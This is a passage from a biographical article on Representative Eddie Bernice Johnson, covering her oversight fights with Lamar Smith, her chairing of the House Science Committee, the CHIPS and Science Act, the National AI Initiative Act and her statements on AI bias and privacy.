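Congress has a right to check how agencies spend public money, and an official can check whether the NSF followed its own rules without re-judging the science. Johnson did not really answer that point in her first letter, but she made a better case in her letter of 30 September 2014. She told Smith that his campaign was indefensible unless he could explain what he wanted to achieve and why he needed these files. Without that explanation, it looked like "a fishing expedition, pure and simple", she wrote in a passage quoted by the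 American Institute of Physics.

Events also supported her warnings about confidentiality. Confidential review material leaked at least twice, and conservative news outlets ran articles about the grants with disparaging comments from Smith, according to Gizmodo's *The GOP Intensifies Its Attacks*.

In 2015 Johnson and Smith fought over climate science. Researchers at the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) had published a study that found no recent pause in global warming, and Smith subpoenaed the agency's internal communications about it. Johnson accused him of harassing climate scientists without identifying anything they had done wrong. According to *Criticizing Smith's NOAA Harassing and Anti-science Hype-driven Witch-hunting Fishing Expedition* (2015), an enthusiastic article on the liberal site Daily Kos, Smith ignored her first letter and threatened NOAA's leaders,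 so she sent a second of more than five pages. But Smith could issue subpoenas without her consent, so she could only make his inquiry politically damaging for him.

Johnson and Smith could still work together on other subjects. In October 2017 the committee began investigating sexual harassment in science. The following January they jointly asked the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, to report on harassment by researchers with federal funding. Their request covered five agencies, including NASA and the NSF, according to the House Science Committee Democrats' *Chairman and Ranking Member Call on GAO to Examine Sexual Harassment* (2018). Smith retired from Congress a year later, and Johnson took over as chair.

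## What did she do as chair of the Science Committee, and what followed?

Democrats won the House on 6 November 2018, and the next day Johnson said she would seek the chair. In *Ranking Member Johnson Statement on Election Results and Seeking Chairmanship* (2018), she named three priorities: keeping the United States ahead in innovation, addressing climate change, and restoring the committee's credibility as a place that respected science. She also promised "serious oversight", which she said the committee had neglected under Republicans. When she took over in January 2019, she was the only Texan chairing a committee in either chamber of Congress, according to The Texas Tribune.

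### Climate science and bipartisan bills

The full committee held its first hearing that February, on climate science. In *Chairwoman Johnson Opening Statement for State of Climate Science Hearing* (2019), Johnson treated it as established that humans were responsible for global warming, and she wanted the committee to move on to limiting the damage. Her witnesses included scientists who had worked on two recent assessments of the evidence. By contrast, at a climate hearing Smith called in March 2017, three of the four witnesses were critics of mainstream climate science or of how scientists presented it. Eos' *Johnson Plans to Restore Credibility to House Science Committee* predicted a very different focus under Johnson.

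She complained that the Trump administration was ignoring its own scientists. As chair she could question its officials in public, but any climate law still had to pass the Republican Senate and get Trump's signature.

Frank Lucas, an Oklahoma Republican, became ranking member. At the February hearing he accepted that industrial activity had contributed to climate change, so he and Johnson had less to fight about than she and Smith had. In *Statement by Chairwoman Eddie Bernice Johnson (D-TX) Full Committee Business Meeting* (2019), she said she hoped that a focus on research and education would help the parties work together, and it mostly did. *Former Science Committee Chair Eddie Bernice Johnson Dead at 89* (Thomas, 2024) says she worked to keep the committee "a haven for bipartisan cooperation". The committee's subject helped, since members of both parties have universities and laboratories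 in their districts.

One early bill grew out of the inquiry into sexual harassment that she had begun with Smith. It would have funded research on harassment in science, and it called for more consistent policies across the agencies that award grants. The House passed it in July 2019, but the Senate did not take it up.

### The STEM Opportunities Act and CHIPS and Science

Johnson had spent more than a decade proposing versions of what became the STEM Opportunities Act (STEM stands for science, technology, engineering and mathematics). She introduced it again in 2019, with Lucas. The bill required federal research agencies to collect better data on who applies for grants and who gets them. It also called for them to be flexible with researchers caring for children or relatives, for example by extending a grant. Universities could win money to recruit and keep staff from underrepresented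 groups.

Both bills became law as part of the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, which combined subsidies for American computer chip factories with a broad plan for federal research. Johnson's committee did much of the work on that plan. In June 2021 the House had voted 345 to 67 for her bill to expand the NSF. Senate leaders wanted faster growth, concentrated on a few technologies in which the United States was competing with China. Johnson's bill put more weight on broad social problems and on who got to become a scientist. Negotiators spent much of the next year reconciling the two chambers' plans.

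The cooperation broke down the day before the House vote, when Senate Democrats announced a deal on a separate climate and tax bill and Republican leaders told their members to oppose CHIPS and Science. Lucas, who had helped write the research provisions, reluctantly voted against it. The House still passed it on 28 July by 243 to 187, with 24 Republicans in favour, and President Joe Biden signed it on 9 August.

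Thomas calls the act the committee's signature achievement under Johnson. She helped pass the chip subsidies, and several tributes after her death credited her with them, but her influence is much clearer in the science half of the law.

The research half was also less secure. The act itself appropriated about $52.7 billion for the chip programmes, so that money was available. It only authorized spending on research, including about $81 billion for the NSF over five years, and later Congresses supplied far less. For the 2024 fiscal year, the act authorized about $15.6 billion for the NSF, but Congress appropriated about $9.1 billion, less than the year before.

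### The National AI Initiative Act

Johnson and Lucas introduced H.R. 6216, the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act, on 12 March 2020, with two other Democrats and two other Republicans. Lucas warned that without a national strategy the country would lose its "narrow global advantage" in AI, according to the House Science Committee.

The bill's main purpose was to coordinate work that federal agencies were already doing separately. According to the text in the U.S. House of Representatives' *National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020* (2020), it would:

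- create an office within the White House's science policy office to coordinate the initiative, alongside a committee of federal agencies that would write a strategic plan and update it at least every three years;
- set up an advisory committee of outside experts, whose subjects would include "progress towards artificial general intelligence";
- fund a network of AI research institutes, each focused on one sector, such as health or farming, or on a problem common to many;
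- have the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency, develop standards and a framework for managing AI's risks.

The standards and framework were to be voluntary, and the bill barred NIST from using the framework to require any particular product or solution. Other provisions covered AI teaching from primary school upwards, a study of AI's effect on jobs and a review of how much computing power researchers would need.

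The bill authorized about $6.34 billion over the fiscal years 2021 to 2025: $4.80 billion for the NSF, $1.15 billion for the Department of Energy and $0.39 billion for NIST. McLaughlin, in *The National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act Could Strengthen U.S. AI Leadership*, rounded this up to "nearly $6.5 billion" and called the bill Congress's most ambitious attempt yet to advance AI. He was writing for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that had endorsed the bill. By his own figures, though, the government already planned to spend $1 billion on non-defence AI research in 2020, and the bill authorized about $1.13 billion for its first year. Much of that would probably have paid for work already under way.

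The bill's supporters included Amazon Web Services, IBM, Carnegie Mellon University and the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks from AI, according to the House Science Committee's *H.R. 6216, National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020* (2020). IBM and the software company Workday specifically praised the risk framework. The bill paid for research and training and imposed no duties on companies, so they had little reason to object.

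H.R. 6216 gained 17 sponsors, 11 Democrats and six Republicans, but died in the Science Committee without a vote, according to LegiScan's *National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020*. This was probably because Johnson and Lucas had found a faster route. Congress passes a National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) every year to set defence policy, and members often attach other bills to it. Kendra Horn, an Oklahoma Democrat who had cosponsored H.R. 6216, also sat on the Armed Services Committee, which writes the NDAA. She offered an amendment there based on Johnson's bill, according to the House Science Committee's *Chairwoman Johnson Applauds Inclusion of Artificial Intelligence Initiative in NDAA* (2020), and the Armed Services Committee accepted it.

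The House passed the NDAA on 21 July by 295 to 125. Johnson was then one of the negotiators who settled the differences with the Senate. According to LegiScan's *William M. (Mac) Thornberry National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2021*, the House approved the final text on 8 December by 335 to 78 and the Senate on 11 December by 84 to 13. In a joint statement reported by the House Science Committee, Johnson and Lucas predicted that the AI act would be one of their committee's "signature achievements" that year.

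President Trump vetoed the defence bill on 23 December because he wanted Congress to repeal legal protections for social media companies, according to Axios' *Congress overrides Trump's veto of defense spending bill* (2021). His objection was unrelated to the bill's AI provisions. The House voted to override the veto by 322 to 87 on 28 December, and the Senate did so by 81 to 13 on 1 January 2021, when the AI provisions became law. It was the only veto Congress overrode in his first term.

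These margins are weak evidence of how much support the AI act had. In the Senate's closing debate, printed in the Congressional Record as *William M. (Mac) Thornberry National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2021* (2021), the two senators managing the bill talked about troops, China and a Russian cyberattack, but neither mentioned AI.

The final 2020 law kept the main structure of H.R. 6216 but weakened one provision. The original bill would have required all applicants for NSF funding to include an ethics statement on foreseeable risks to society. In the final law, Congress only asked the agency to report on its options. Congress returned to the idea in the CHIPS and Science Act, where it told the NSF to build such considerations into its applications.

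The White House opened the coordinating office in January 2021, and the Commerce Department named the first members of the advisory committee in April 2022. NIST published its framework in January 2023, the month Johnson left Congress. The framework and the institutes both continued after the Trump administration returned in 2025. That July, the administration's AI Action Plan called on NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from the framework, and the NSF announced another $100 million for AI institutes. The law remains in force in late 2026 because the initiative does not expire until 2031. Its spending authorizations ran out in September 2025, but programmes can continue without them if Congress appropriates the money.

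### What she said about AI

Johnson spoke about AI at several hearings between 2018 and 2022, and discrimination was the issue she raised most often. As ranking member, she called on the committee to help prevent "algorithmic bias" in *Ranking Member Johnson's Opening Statement for Artificial Intelligence Hearing* (2018). In *Chairwoman Johnson's Opening Statement for AI Ethics Hearing* (2019), she gave examples of AI systems that had discriminated by sex when showing job advertisements and by race when predicting crime. She said that AI had no agenda of its own, but that designers could build in their own prejudices without noticing and then train the system on biased data.

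Her witnesses that day included Joy Buolamwini of the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against bias in AI, and Jack Clark, then at OpenAI, according to COSSA's *House Science Committee Hosts Hearing on Societal and Ethical Implications*. Johnson criticised the White House's AI strategy for treating ethics as "an add-on". She wanted researchers to consider ethics from the earliest stage, and H.R. 6216 reflected this aim nine months later.

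In *Chairwoman Johnson's Opening Statement for Hearing on AI and the Workforce* (2019), she urged caution about AI's effect on jobs. She said other countries' investments were creating pressure to "race headlong" towards adopting AI, but a system that seemed able to do a task should not necessarily do it, at least without a person involved. She proposed research on how people and AI could work together, and better retraining.

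The hearing two days later was on online disinformation. In *Chairwoman Johnson's Opening Statement for Online Disinformation Hearing* (2019), Johnson admitted that she was not well versed in what a "deep neural network" was. She worried that automated accounts would drown out her constituents' real comments. As a warning, she cited the Soviet campaign to convince people that the US government had created AIDS, a claim many Black Americans came to believe. She dated the campaign's start to around her time in the Carter administration, but it began in 1983.

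In December 2019 she backed a bill by Anthony Gonzalez, an Ohio Republican, on deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, video or audio. The bill directed the NSF and NIST to support research on detecting them. In *Statement by Chairwoman Eddie Bernice Johnson (D-TX) on H.R. 4355* (2019), she said there were "no sure-fire methods" for doing so. The bill became law a year later.

In June 2020 Johnson introduced a bill to fund research into policing, including police use of facial recognition, according to MeriTalk's *Promoting Fair and Effective Policing Through Research Act*. By 2022 facial recognition had become much more accurate, and she focused on privacy. In her *Opening Statement for Hearing on Privacy in the Age of Biometrics* (2022), she asked how long a company should be able to keep a person's image and whether anyone should be able to buy a recording of someone's voice without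 consent.

In her *Opening Statement for State of U.S. Competitiveness in Critical Technologies Hearing* (2020), she also warned that non-defence research budgets had stagnated for 15 years and that a country that did not lead would have little say over global norms for AI.

She nearly always proposed research, education and voluntary standards as remedies. She came closest to calling for regulation when she talked about companies. In 2019 she called for a "serious conversation" about what to expect of social media platforms and thought the government would probably need new tools. At a 2022 hearing she warned of firms that would "put profit over privacy", but the bills she recommended there funded research and standards and imposed no rules on those firms. This may reflect her committee's powers as much as her own views, since other committees write most rules for business.

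Lucas (2023), in *Opening Statement of Chairman Frank Lucas*, used the AI act to argue for restraint, warning against "rushing to regulate" AI and presenting the act as the start of the committee's "measured approach". Three months before she retired from Congress, Johnson had said in her *Opening Statement for Hearing on Managing the Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (2022) that the act's programmes would be "key to grappling with" the questions AI raised. She also said she wanted to discuss what more the country could do, but did not say whether that should include binding rules.

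In these statements, she also did not discuss the possibility that advanced AI could cause a global catastrophe. Her one reference to "hostile terminators" was about films. The Future of Life Institute's endorsement of her bill is not evidence that she shared its concerns.

### Retirement and death

In 2019 Johnson said she would run once more, in 2020, and then retire. She won but did not confirm her departure until November 2021. According to Fortune's *Eddie Bernice Johnson, trailblazing Texas politician, dies at 88* (2024), she repeatedly delayed her retirement.

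She wanted Jasmine Crockett, a lawyer in her first term in the Texas House, to succeed her. Crockett told The Texas Tribune that Johnson had called to ask her to run, and that she had never imagined Johnson knew of her work. Crockett won the Dallas seat in 2022 with Johnson's endorsement.

Johnson died on 31 December 2023, aged 89. Days later her family said she had died of an infection after back surgery. They blamed a Dallas rehabilitation centre, where they said staff had left her lying in her own waste. They gave notice of a medical negligence claim and settled it in June 2024, so no court ruled on the allegations.

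### The programme named after her

In 2023 the NSF's INCLUDES programme was renamed after Johnson in recognition of her work on diversity in science. The agency had started it in 2016 to bring universities, schools, employers and community groups together to widen participation in science and engineering.

In April 2025, under the second Trump administration, the NSF began cancelling grants that it said no longer matched its priorities. It announced that efforts to widen participation had to be open to all Americans and could not favour some groups over others. INCLUDES projects were among those that lost their grants. In August 2026 the NSF archived the programme's funding call.
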